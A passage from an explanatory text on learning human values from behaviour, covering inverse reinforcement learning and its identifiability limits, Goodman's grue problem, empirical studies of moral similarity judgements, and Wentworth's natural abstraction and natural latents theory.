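An assistant that acts on a guess about what Marta wants therefore takes a large risk. Its regret is the difference between the reward Marta could have got and the reward she gets with its help. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret. Marta's behaviour cannot rule out that reward function.

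### Why the simplest explanation need not win

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. An observer could likewise choose the planner and reward function with the shortest combined description.

Suppose the shortest program for Marta's policy is a million bits long. Any planner and reward function that fit the policy can produce it with extra instructions to apply one to the other, which might take 20 bits. So no pair that fits can be more than 20 bits shorter than the policy's shortest program. Adding a reward function that is zero everywhere, and instructions to ignore it, turns the policy into the degenerate pair for fixed habits. If these additions take 50 bits, the fixed-habits pair is at most 70 bits longer than the shortest pair that fits. Similar arguments work for perfect pursuit and perfect avoidance.

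Adding one minus sign to the reward function and another to the planner reverses what the person wants without changing the predicted behaviour. Every sensible explanation therefore has a counterpart of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite.

Because description length depends on the programming language, Mindermann and Armstrong exclude languages built to favour the sensible explanation. They call a language reasonable if turning any pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its reversed twin, adds at most c bits to the description, for a c that seems "intuitively low enough". Ordinary programming languages probably qualify, since finding the highest score or changing a sign takes only a line or two. But there is no agreed account of which languages are reasonable.

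The proof shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest possible length, so a sensible explanation could still be shorter and much more probable. A common way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve the probability for every extra bit. If the weak-will explanation were 70 bits shorter than the fixed-habits one, it would be about 10²¹ times as probable. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore need a further claim, that sensible explanations are much longer than degenerate ones, which they state as a conjecture and support informally.

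They point out that a sensible explanation of behaviour must include the exact strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. But much of this detail is already in the policy, so including it need not make the explanation longer than the policy.

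Mindermann and Armstrong's better argument is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which choices were rational in a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one interpretation of someone's behaviour therefore requires information about the interpreter that isn't in the policy. Mindermann and Armstrong add that people have long looked for a simple way to separate wants from mistakes and haven't found one.

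The conjecture could still be false. If Dennett is right that beliefs and desires are an efficient way to compress what people do, the shortest program for Marta's behaviour might contain something like a wish to lose weight and a weakness for cake, and weak will could then be the shortest explanation. Even so, the reversed version would be only slightly longer, and it might be shorter in an equally reasonable programming language that has a built-in command for finding the lowest score but not the highest.

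### Other measures of simplicity

Perfect pursuit is a wasteful way to compute Marta's behaviour, because the program has to run her whole policy again to score each possible act. An observer could penalise this by counting running time as well as length. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows that this penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the fixed habits program takes hardly any longer to run than the policy.

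Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because the fixed-habits explanation has the simplest possible reward function, and perfect pursuit and perfect avoidance have very simple planners. Requiring the two parts to be about equally long would exclude all three explanations but allow mixtures, such as fixed habits on weekdays and perfect pursuit at weekends. If this requirement allowed weak will, it would also allow reversed weak will, since a minus sign hardly changes the length of either part.

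### If the observer knows the planner

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) assumes that people are noisily rational, choosing better options more often, and that the observer knows how noisy they are. Even then, behaviour in one environment is not enough to determine their rewards. If there are n situations with k possible acts in each, the observer has to find n × k rewards. The frequencies of the acts in each situation must add up to 1, so they provide only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves one unknown per situation: how good it is to be there, counting everything that might follow.

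Suppose Marta can have cake at the family table or an apple alone at her desk, and she takes the cake 73% of the time. With κ = 1, as in the example of the two fruits, the cake and the company are together worth 1 unit more than the apple and the solitude. The observer can't tell how much of this difference is due to the cake. Then the family starts serving both foods at the table, and Marta takes the cake 27% of the time. The apple must be worth 1 unit more than the cake, so company is worth 2 units more than solitude.

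Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to recover the reward function if the environments differ enough in where actions lead or in how much the person discounts the future. Only a constant added to every reward remains unknown, and it doesn't affect any choice.

In a single environment, other changes to the reward function also leave behaviour the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the remaining uncertainty as a "state-dependent potential", which no amount of data from that environment can remove. Adding such a potential to the reward is roughly like paying someone to enter a room and taking the money back when they leave. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that several reward functions can also fit people's comparisons between courses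 of action equally well, even with unlimited data.

An ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can cause mistakes in another. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a reward function learned in one environment may lead to the wrong actions when the consequences of those actions change. An observer who thought Marta's choices depended only on the cake could have predicted them perfectly under the old seating arrangement, but would have served her the wrong food under the new one.

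Watching someone in more environments doesn't help an observer who has no idea what the planner is. An explanation based on fixed habits can include a separate habit for each seating arrangement, so it fits Marta's behaviour in both.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

People do not follow any of the standard planners exactly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how wrong an observer's assumption about how people plan can be before the inference fails. Assuming perfect rationality leaves no margin for error. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will still work out which policies are best if the act a person chooses most often in each situation is the best one for them.

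This covers many kinds of carelessness, but not Marta's weak will, because what she does most often in the evening is worse for her by her own standards. To learn how Marta would rank the policies below the best one, the observer needs a more accurate planner. The assumption that she is noisily rational can then be wrong only about how noisy she is.

Mistakes about how people discount the future are more dangerous. Standard models of planning assume a constant discount rate, but many people would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days and also choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the assumed rate, or in the observer's beliefs about what actions lead to, can produce a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. This is a worst case, and it may not arise if the observer can rule out enough reward functions beforehand.

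An observer who assumes the wrong planner may not notice the mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the method still has a well-defined reward function as its answer, but that this function may not be the person's own.

Inference can work well when its assumption is close enough to the truth. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers used 110 million trips on Google Maps to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Most travellers know where they want to go and roughly how to get there, so noisy rationality is a better assumption for them than for Marta in the evening. However, the reward function was not compact, since it had 360 million parameters.

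Inferring the preferences of people who are still discovering what they like requires a different model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of a viewer who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. An observer who assumes only that the viewer's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero can learn which kind is best by copying the viewer's latest choice. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the viewer likes the other kinds, because someone who now watches only thrillers doesn't show whether they prefer comedies to westerns. The observer can learn this by counting choices if the viewer remains noisily rational and the viewer's estimates of what they like become accurate.

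### Learning the mistakes from data

Researchers could also try to learn the planner from data, along with the reward function. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with 12 kinds of simulated agent moving around small mazes. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations and some misjudged risks. The researchers used a neural network as the planner and gave each method 8,000 examples of an agent's behaviour. They then planned new routes using the inferred rewards and measured how much of the possible reward these routes collected.

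| What the method assumed | Reward collected, average for all 12 agents | Moves predicted in new mazes, unbiased agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is perfectly rational | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| The agent is noisily rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Rewards are known for 7,000 of the examples | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| The planner starts out rational and can then change | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| The planner can start out as anything | 2.6% | 72.4% |

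Without an initial assumption that the agent was rational, the network predicted the agent's moves best but learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted. This is expected from Mindermann and Armstrong's result, since there are many ways to predict an agent's behaviour and most of them are wrong about what the agent wants.

The methods that learned the biases did better on average than those that assumed a standard planner, but the network was an imprecise planner. For the unbiased agent, an exact planner collected 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 86.9% for the method with known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. They could measure this only because they had chosen the agents' rewards themselves, which nobody can do for a real person.

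*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using behaviour collected on tasks where the rewards are known. This avoids having to describe people's biases. But someone must first decide what people wanted in the training tasks, and the model will repeat any mistakes they make.

An observer who knows about a person's bias can even learn more about their preferences from biased behaviour than from rational behaviour. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away regardless of which reward they prefer, so the observer can't tell which one that is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the one they like better. To interpret this correctly, the observer has to know that the person is an optimist.

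### Asking Marta

If Marta told the observer that she wants to lose weight, that would not by itself show which explanation is right, because her policy already includes everything she would say. In the perfect-pursuit explanation, saying "I shouldn't have eaten that" is one more thing she wants to do, and in the fixed-habits explanation it is one more habit. Her regret counts as evidence that the cake was a mistake only if the observer assumes that people usually mean it when they express regret. That assumption is often reasonable, but a guest who says "I really shouldn't" while taking a second slice may just be polite.

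Skalse and Abate treat every source of data as depending on the reward function, so a learner always needs a model of that dependence. Speech and questionnaires can add a lot of information, but only if the learner assumes something about how people's answers relate to their values.

Looking inside Marta's head would raise the same problem. In an example from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and stays in, though Bob acts as if his is stronger. She may want to win money and think, from her cards, that she probably will. Or she may want Bob to win, because she is trying to seduce him, and think, from his confidence, that he probably will. If Alice were a computer program, the code might show which of these she was calculating. But brain cells have no names to read, and even in a program,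 a reader would have to trust that a variable called "chance of winning" meant what its name suggests.

The observer may also be wrong about what Marta believes. She might eat cake because she thinks it contains few calories. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to an agent's beliefs about how the world works, which behaviour also only partly reveals, and examines which acts remain possible when circumstances change.

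### The assumptions people share

Most onlookers would nevertheless agree that Marta wants to lose weight and gives in to temptation. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they include standards for what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

An observer needs several such assumptions to work out what Marta wants. Assuming that people's acts usually serve their wants rules out fixed habits, perfect avoidance and reversed weak will as explanations of her behaviour. But it favours perfect pursuit, in which she always does exactly what she wants, because nobody could be more rational than that. The observer can rule this out by also assuming that people want a fairly stable set of outcomes, such as health, pleasure and company, and don't want each act simply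 because they perform it. Shah and colleagues made a similar restriction by attaching rewards to places in the maze and not to moves.

An observer with both assumptions might still conclude that Marta enjoys cake and also enjoys making resolutions. Onlookers reject this because they know that tempted people overvalue what is in front of them, so they give more weight to what she says in the morning than to what she does in the evening. They take it as further evidence when Marta and her friends agree that the cake was a mistake.

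Children may learn some of these assumptions when adults tell them which choices they will regret. But a child who knew nothing about wants or mistakes could not understand such a lesson, so children must already have some of the assumptions, perhaps by inheritance. Some may also vary between cultures. Miller found that Americans and Indians explain people's behaviour differently. They might therefore infer different values from the same acts.

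Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few simple assumptions and enough data would be sufficient to recover values from behaviour. If so, Marta's values could still have a short description for a learner that starts with those assumptions. A learner that relied on compression alone might correctly predict what she does every evening and still have no reason to hide the cake rather than serve it.

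## Which cases must count as similar?

Suppose an observer has correctly concluded that Marta wants to lose weight but gives in to cake. To help her, the observer must also judge whether she would regret a biscuit or a second helping of pasta. The observer can apply what it knows about cake to these foods only if they are like cake in the way that matters to her. Any learner that generalizes beyond its examples relies on some assumption about which cases are alike. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in the 1950s that the examples alone cannot supply this assumption.

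### Green and grue

Goodman invented the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, say the start of 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second rule predicts that emeralds first examined in 2100 or later will be blue.

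Moral rules have the same problem. A child who has only seen adults condemn theft has equally good evidence for "theft is wrong" and for "theft is wrong until 2100 and fine afterwards".

Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" for mentioning a date, because whether a word's definition mentions one depends on the speaker's vocabulary. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise", so for them "green" would be the word that mentions a date. Goodman's solution was that people should prefer the words they have already used in successful predictions. This describes what people do, but it doesn't help a learner that has no such history.

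In a later essay, Goodman argued that we learn almost nothing from being told that two things are similar until the speaker adds in what respect. In his example of luggage at an airport, an onlooker notices the shape and colour of the bags, the pilot cares about their weight, and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. They would disagree about which bags were most alike without any of them being wrong.

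### Three acts and eight groupings

In the 1960s, the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a theorem that makes the same point by counting. Take three acts: (A) lying to a friend, (B) lying to a stranger and (C) stealing from a stranger. Any property picks out the group of acts that have it. "Is a lie" picks out A and B, and "wrongs a stranger" picks out B and C. Three acts can form eight groups: the empty group, three with one act, three with two acts and one with all three.

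Each pair of objects belongs together in two of these groups. A and B, for example, share {A, B} and {A, B, C}. If every group counts equally, no pair is more alike than any other. The same holds for n objects, where every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² groups. Watanabe called this the ugly duckling theorem, because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

Readers may want to exclude the group {A, C} by giving it a weight of zero, because "lies to friends or thefts from strangers" sounds as artificial as the disjunction that defines jade. This is one way to weight the groups unequally, which the theorem shows a learner must do before it can judge some pairs of acts more alike than others.

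Equal weights also make learning impossible here, as they did with the table of 16 verdicts. If the word "wrong" is equally likely to refer to any of the eight groups, hearing that A is wrong leaves B and C each with the same 50% chance of being wrong as before. Suppose instead that the learner starts out thinking the group of lies is three times as likely as each of the others. Hearing that A is wrong then raises the chance for B to 67% and lowers the chance for C to 33%. The learner can infer something about one lie from a verdict on another because it already expected lies to share a verdict.

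### Concepts as regions

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors has a theory of what these expectations look like in people. Gärdenfors and Zenker (2015) argue that learning a concept depends closely on similarity, which theories based on symbols or associations have trouble representing. Gärdenfors represents concepts as regions in a conceptual space, where the distance between two points is how different they seem. The space for colours, for example, has the dimensions of hue, intensity and lightness.

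Gärdenfors proposes that natural concepts are convex regions, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. If two shades are both blue, so is every shade between them. Grue fails this test because, on a chart with colour on one axis and date of first examination on the other, a green emerald first examined in 2080 and a blue one first examined in 2110 are both grue, but the point halfway between them, a blue-green emerald first examined in 2095, is not.

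But green would fail the test on a chart with an axis from grue to bleen. Gärdenfors therefore has to explain why people use the axes they do, and he appeals to evolution. Animals whose sense of similarity led to good predictions were more likely to survive. The same could be true of some moral similarities, because someone who groups acts differently from their neighbours will often fail to predict what makes those neighbours angry.

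Convex concepts are also easy to learn. A learner can remember one typical example of each concept and assign every new case to the nearest example. With straight-line distances, the resulting regions, called Voronoi cells, are always convex. According to *Cheaper Spaces*, researchers most often build such a space by asking people to rate how similar pairs of items are. Multidimensional scaling can then turn the ratings into a map.

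### A map of moral principles

Peterson (2017), in *Moralens geometri* ("The geometry of morality"), applies this approach to the ethics of technology. He starts from Aristotle's advice to treat like cases alike. He represents each moral problem as a point, and each of five principles covers the region around a paradigm case, one to which that principle obviously applies. The principles concern costs and benefits, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. Someone facing a new problem finds the nearest paradigm case and applies its principle.

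To test the method, Peterson asked 583 students at Texas A&M University to compare ten cases. Between 30 and 52 students rated each pair on a scale from 0 (morally identical) to 7 (nothing morally in common). The most similar pair averaged 0.9 and the least similar 4.8. The students also chose a principle for each case. For the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which went ahead despite warnings of leaks, 89.5% chose precaution.

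On a two-dimensional map of the ratings, nearly every case fell in the region for the principle that most students applied to it. The two exceptions were cases to which most students applied the precautionary principle, but one fell in the region for sustainability and the other in the region for fairness. Some agreement was to be expected, because Peterson had placed the centre of each region at the average position of the cases to which most students applied that principle.

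Peterson develops the method in *The Ethics of Technology*. In a review of the book, Shrader-Frechette repeats Goodman's question about the respect in which two things are similar. One student might compare two cases by how catastrophic the consequences could be, and another by how fair they are. Averaging their answers would mix two different concepts.

Two people can agree on every fact of a case and on the paradigm cases, yet apply different values because they weight the facts differently. Suppose the paradigm case for precaution scores 10 for danger and 0 for unfairness, the paradigm case for fairness scores 0 for danger and 10 for unfairness, and a new case scores 6 and 8. The new case is 8.9 units from the precaution paradigm and 6.3 from the fairness paradigm, so fairness applies. If someone gives danger more importance and doubles all distances along that axis, the distances become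 11.3 and 12.2, so precaution applies.

Shrader-Frechette also objects that the short case descriptions suggest their own answers. For example, the greenhouse gas case mentions only facts relevant to sustainability. Lokhorst's (2018) review, *Martin Peterson*, adds that four or six principles would divide the map just as well as five, so the geometry does not show that the five are the right ones.

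### How much people agree

Peterson and the psychologist Steven Verheyen later ran another test with 475 engineering students and kept the data from 392 of them. This time, each student compared all 45 pairs of ten cases, two for each principle, instead of only a few pairs. In a three-dimensional map of the average ratings, the two cases for each principle lay close together. This held even for students who rated the similarities before they saw the principles, so the list of principles had not prompted this grouping. In a two-dimensional map, the cases for autonomy and fairness overlapped.

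The average ratings were stable, with a reliability of 0.99, but the correlation between two students' ratings averaged only 0.29 in one version of the survey and 0.23 in the other. Like the national averages on the Inglehart–Welzel map, the average rating is a much weaker guide to any one person than to the group. If each student's ratings combine a shared pattern with personal departures from it, the shared pattern explains less than 30% of the variance in a typical student's ratings.

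The map's overall layout was also less reliable than its closest pairs. When Verheyen and Peterson kept only one case for each principle, most of the maps were not detectably more orderly than maps made from shuffled ratings. The students could tell that two cases about fairness belonged together, but their ratings showed little sign of a stable distance between principles such as fairness and sustainability.

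### Similar for what purpose?

In *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, Landy and Bartels (2017) asked 372 Americans how likely a person who had done one thing was to do another, without using the word "similar". For example, how likely is someone who pushes into a queue to drive past an injured man? The acts violated six moral concerns: the five in Haidt's original questionnaire (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) and liberty. The researchers chose violations of about equal wrongness, so that participants would not simply expect bad people to do bad things. They also included rude acts and harmless ones.

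Participants treated violations of care, fairness, loyalty and authority as closely related to one another and to rudeness, a group Landy and Bartels call "propriety". They treated violations of purity and liberty as separate from this group and from each other. Participants gave a 56% chance that someone who had violated either care or authority would also violate the other, averaged over the two directions. The same average was 45% for care and liberty and 38% for authority and purity.

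This differs from the pattern in what people say they value. People who care strongly about fairness also tend to care about preventing harm, while loyalty, authority and purity form a second cluster. Both results can hold, because someone can think obedience matters little and still expect a person who insults the boss to be inconsiderate in other ways. So Americans relate the same wrongs in at least two ways, depending on whether they are saying what matters to them or predicting what someone will do.

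Purity violations may have stood apart partly because they are rare. Landy and Bartels therefore ran another experiment, with 367 participants, to measure how much learning about one act changed people's estimate for another. Learning about an act from the same group in their own taxonomy raised the estimate by an average of 13.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for an act from a different group. When they grouped the acts as Haidt's theory suggests, the figures were 11.6 and 5.3. Both groupings partly predicted people's inferences, but theirs did so better.

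McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral judgment as categorization (MJAC)*, expect similarity to shift even more with the situation. They think people learn to classify acts as right or wrong the way they learn to classify anything else, through practice in pursuing their goals. A toothbrush and a spare shirt have little in common until someone is packing a suitcase. Similarly, a professor marking essays may see plagiarism as a typical wrong, but hardly think about it when worrying about colleagues' insecure contracts. Repetition makes some classifications so habitual that they look like the result of fixed rules.

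McHugh and colleagues describe the parallels between moral judgement and other classification as suggestive, not conclusive. A theory that predicts so many kinds of variation is also hard to refute, though one prediction is testable: the acts people most often and most consistently hear condemned will seem the most typical wrongs, even among equally serious ones. If the theory is right, a learner needs a rule for how similarity changes with people's goals, and the description of those people's values has to include it.

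### Giving a learner human similarities

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested how much a learner gains from sharing people's sense of similarity. They call the match between two sets of similarity ratings representational alignment, and measure it by the correlation between them. Their learners predict how people will score a new act from the scores of acts they have already tried. For one of these learners, called Gaussian process regression, the formula is

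predicted score = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here y lists the known scores, K contains the similarities among the known acts, and K* contains the similarities between the known acts and the new one.

Suppose the learner knows that stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper scores −40 and asking a police officer for directions scores +30, and that these acts have nothing in common. K then makes no difference, and the learner predicts the score of a new act by multiplying each known act's score by that act's similarity to the new one and adding the results. If the new act is refusing to pay a taxi driver, a learner that gives it a similarity of 0.8 to stealing and 0.1 to asking directions predicts −32 + 3 = −29. The sentence about the taxi is closer in length to the one about the police officer, so a learner that compares acts by the length of their descriptions might reverse the two similarities and predict −4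 + 24 = +20.

Wynn and colleagues first ran more than 2,300 simulations with 50 imaginary acts. In each round, the learner chose one of ten acts and received a score. The researchers corrupted the learner's similarity ratings by varying amounts. Learners with less accurate ratings needed more rounds and chose more immoral acts. Across three kinds of learner, accuracy correlated with the number of rounds needed at −0.61 to −0.74 and with the number of immoral acts at −0.70 to −0.80. Below a certain level of accuracy, the learners did worse than one that ignored similarity.

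In an earlier version, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) calculated the similarity of two acts as 6 minus the difference between the acts' moral scores. A learner with uncorrupted ratings therefore already had most of the answers, so it is unsurprising that the best learners in the simulations succeeded.

The experiment with real ratings is a better test, because one group of 200 people rated how similar the acts were and a separate group of 200 scored each act for morality and nine other qualities, such as fairness, loyalty and enjoyability. The researchers used 50 short descriptions of acts, which make 1,225 pairs, and averaged more than 20 ratings for each pair and 20 for each score. The learner practised on 25 acts for 1,000 rounds and then chose among the other 25 for 1,000 rounds without feedback. In the table, a bad choice is one that scored below 50 out of 100.

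| What the learner had to learn | Source of its similarities | Average score in practice | Bad choices in practice | Average score on new acts | Bad choices on new acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | People's ratings | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| Morality | Length of description | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |
| Fairness | People's ratings | 94.4 | 15 | 85.4 | 3 |
| Fairness | Length of description | 45.7 | 530 | 51.1 | 430 |
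| Length of description | People's ratings | 70.2 | 72 | 48.3 | 476 |
| Length of description | Length of description | 80.4 | 31 | 44.3 | 531 |

People rated similarity in general, without being told to think about morality, and their ratings still helped the learner a great deal. The ratings did not help it choose new acts with long descriptions, so human similarity judgments are not better for every purpose.

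Wynn and colleagues also took similarities from 20 language models. None matched people's similarities closely (correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.40). Learners that used the more human-like models scored higher for morality on new acts (a correlation of 0.63) and made fewer bad choices there (−0.69). They made slightly more bad choices during practice, but the researchers report that these were mostly acts just below the cut-off and seldom very bad ones. When the researchers gradually moved each model's similarities towards the human ones, the learners improved on every measure. The benefit for new acts appeared for nine of the ten qualities. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because it depends on who is doing the act.

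The choice of acts may have exaggerated the benefit. All 50 came from a collection of examples about justice, and 23 of the descriptions begin with "Refuse" or "Demand", often followed by a petty reason. Anyone who noticed that two acts were both unreasonable demands had already nearly made a moral judgment. A more varied set of acts might give people fewer such clues.

### Whose similarities?

The raters in the Wynn experiment were English-speaking internet users in the United States, Landy and Bartels's participants were also American, and Peterson's students all attended one Texas university. These studies cannot show whether people in different cultures agree about which acts are alike. Landy and Bartels suggest that purity might belong with propriety in places where purity rules are part of everyday life. The Gnau players who rejected generous offers seem to have grouped a large gift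 with debts, while an outsider might have grouped it with kindness.

Suppose a learner with American similarity ratings goes to a place where eating a certain fruit is an insult to the elders. It has already learned that people there condemn insults and don't mind unusual recipes. If its ratings place the fruit near the recipes, it will make the same kind of mistake as the learner that compared sentence lengths. Feedback will correct its prediction about that fruit, but it may make the same mistake with the next forbidden food. Wynn and colleagues found that errors in the similarities between old and new acts did more damage than errors in the similarities among the acts already tried. Their simulations also showed that a learner with badly wrong similarities can do worse than one with none.

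How much a learner must relearn in each culture depends on how the similarity judgements differ. Verheyen and Peterson also fitted a model in which all the students shared one map but each could stretch or shrink its dimensions. Every student gave at least some weight to every dimension. If cultures differ only in this way, a learner that has the shared map needs just a few numbers to adjust it for each new culture. But if people somewhere use a dimension that is missing from the map, as the villagers who went by the moon did, stretching the map won't help.

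The learner would then need new similarity ratings, which take a lot of work to collect. In the Wynn experiment, describing how similar the 50 acts were took 1,225 averages, but recording their scores on all ten qualities took only 500. A separate table of similarities for each culture would therefore save effort only if the learner could use it for many more values or new acts, or could extract it from something people had already produced, such as their writing.

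## Would different learners form the same concept of human values?

If learners arrived at human concepts just by learning to predict the world, nobody would need to collect similarity ratings. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth expects that they often will, an idea he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he claims that for most physical systems, only a small amount of information matters to anything far away, that people's everyday concepts summarise this information, and that many kinds of learner will use much the same summaries.

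A gear contains an enormous number of moving atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. A learner with limited memory can track the angle and ignore the atoms, and any other learner has the same reason to do so. Concepts like this angle resemble natural kinds, though Wentworth identifies them by the information they carry.

If "what humans value" is one of these concepts, a short message could convey it. Picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits, compared with 8,000 bits for Yudkowsky's 1,000-byte description. Human values would still be just as complex, but the learner would already have learned most of what it needs by observing people.

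### Prime numbers and cricket

Calling human values a natural abstraction can mean that any intelligent species would form a concept of these values and perhaps come to share them, as any species that studied arithmetic would probably discover prime numbers. It can also mean something weaker, that a learner would need a concept of what humans value to model humans well. The rules of cricket are natural in this weaker sense. Aliens would be unlikely to invent them, but would have to work them out to predict the players' movements.

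If human values depend on accidents of evolution and culture, the claim about all intelligent species is probably false. The claim about learners who study humans could still be true, even if the values are complicated. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth points out that trees are also a messy product of evolution, yet many neural networks represent "tree" simply, such as by the activity of a single neuron. He compares people's values to trees' branching patterns, since both are properties of something the learner already has a concept of. He estimated a chance of about 70% that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would form a simple representation of human values.

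The things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, could be natural abstractions even if human values are not. A learner might share our concepts of friendship and pain but have no single concept for how much people care about each.

### What two runs of coin flips have in common

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one learner's concept must be available to another. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them by different hidden variables, called latents. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions. The mediation condition is that once Λ is known, neither observation gives any further information about the other:

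P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The redundancy condition is that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Here H(Λ | X₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, after seeing X₁. The permitted error ε is zero in the exact case.

For example, suppose a mint makes two equally common kinds of coin, one that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 40% of the time. Alice flips one coin of unknown kind in two runs of equal length, and her latent is the kind of coin. Mediation holds exactly, because nothing else connects the runs. Whether redundancy holds depends on how long the runs are.

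| Flips in each run | Uncertainty about the kind of coin after one run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 bits |
| 10 | 0.75 bits |
| 100 | 0.08 bits |
| 1,000 | less than a billionth of a bit |

For practical purposes, the kind of coin is therefore a natural latent over two runs of 1,000 flips, but not over two single flips.

According to the theorem, if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob might use that also satisfies mediation. Bob's latent has to account for everything the two runs have in common, including the kind of coin, because either run reveals it. If Bob classifies coins by the machine that stamped them and the year, and this fully explains the connection between the runs, his classification must also reveal whether a coin favours heads. Without redundancy, Alice would have no such guarantee, because Bob could use the whole record of the first run as his latent,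 and that record might not determine hers. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so they contain the same information.

The result also holds approximately. Given Bob's latent, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. For runs of 100 flips, this limit is about 0.17 bits. Wentworth and Lorell work out a harder case, in which the coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1 and each run has 1,000 flips. Someone who sees only the second run has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, mostly because of cases where the coin is nearly fair.

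Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide what they see into parts, because the division affects which latents are natural. Suppose two thermometers hang in the same room. Either reading reveals the temperature, so temperature is a natural latent over the two readings. But someone could record the same data as the average of the readings and the difference between them. The difference reveals only the thermometers' errors, so temperature is no longer a natural latent. As with Goodman's "grue", the result depends on how the learner describes the evidence. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separate in time or space, which is a reasonable choice for coins and probably for people.

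The theorem also doesn't account for limits on computing power. An encrypted diary contains the same information as the original, given the key, but a reader with limited computing power may never recover it. Wentworth and Lorell accept that learners would still have to find out which words refer to which latents. They suggest that learners with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents, but they don't prove it.

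### Marta's choices

Suppose X₁ is all the choices Marta made last year and X₂ is all the choices she has made this year. Her values don't satisfy mediation, because they don't account for everything the two years have in common, such as her salary, her bad knee and her weakness for cake. A complete summary would include these as well as her values, and learners who used different complete summaries might divide them up differently.

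The five explanations of Marta's cake differ in this way, and we can't use the theorem to choose between them, because it counts two latents as equivalent if each can be calculated from the other. By that standard, a list of everything Marta wants is equivalent to the same list with every sign reversed.

Her values do better on redundancy, because an observer with ordinary assumptions about people could conclude from either year that Marta wants to lose weight. Any learner that fully explained the connection between the two years would then have that information somewhere in its model, even if it had no separate concept of her wants. But a learner without the observer's assumptions wouldn't know which calculation to perform on the model to extract it. Similarly, Wentworth argues in *Alignment By Default* that a simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain all the information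 about their values, but someone would still have to find the values in it.

Choosing the parts differently might help to separate Marta's wants from other influences on her choices. If X₁ covers her choices at home and X₂ covers her choices abroad, what they have in common will exclude habits that depend on her own kitchen. It will still include her impatience, which affects her choices in both places.

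### Humanity's values

For humanity as a whole, the parts could be two groups of 10,000 people chosen at random from around the world. The average importance people give to each value would be nearly the same in both groups, so it would satisfy redundancy, but so would average shoe size. The complete summary would cover everything typical of humans, not only values. Wentworth expects such a summary to separate roughly into components, with values as one of them, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

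If the parts are instead whole societies, redundancy limits the concept to what an observer could learn from any one of them. General approval of helping one's family might qualify, but the way a society ranks family against the group would not. The conflict between growth and protection values would also be excluded, because it hardly appears in Turkish answers. The little that remained would fail mediation, because some societies also share religions and laws that others lack. A learner who looks for what every society has in common would therefore form a much less detailed concept of "what humans value" than one who studies random samples of humanity.

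### Talking about what people want

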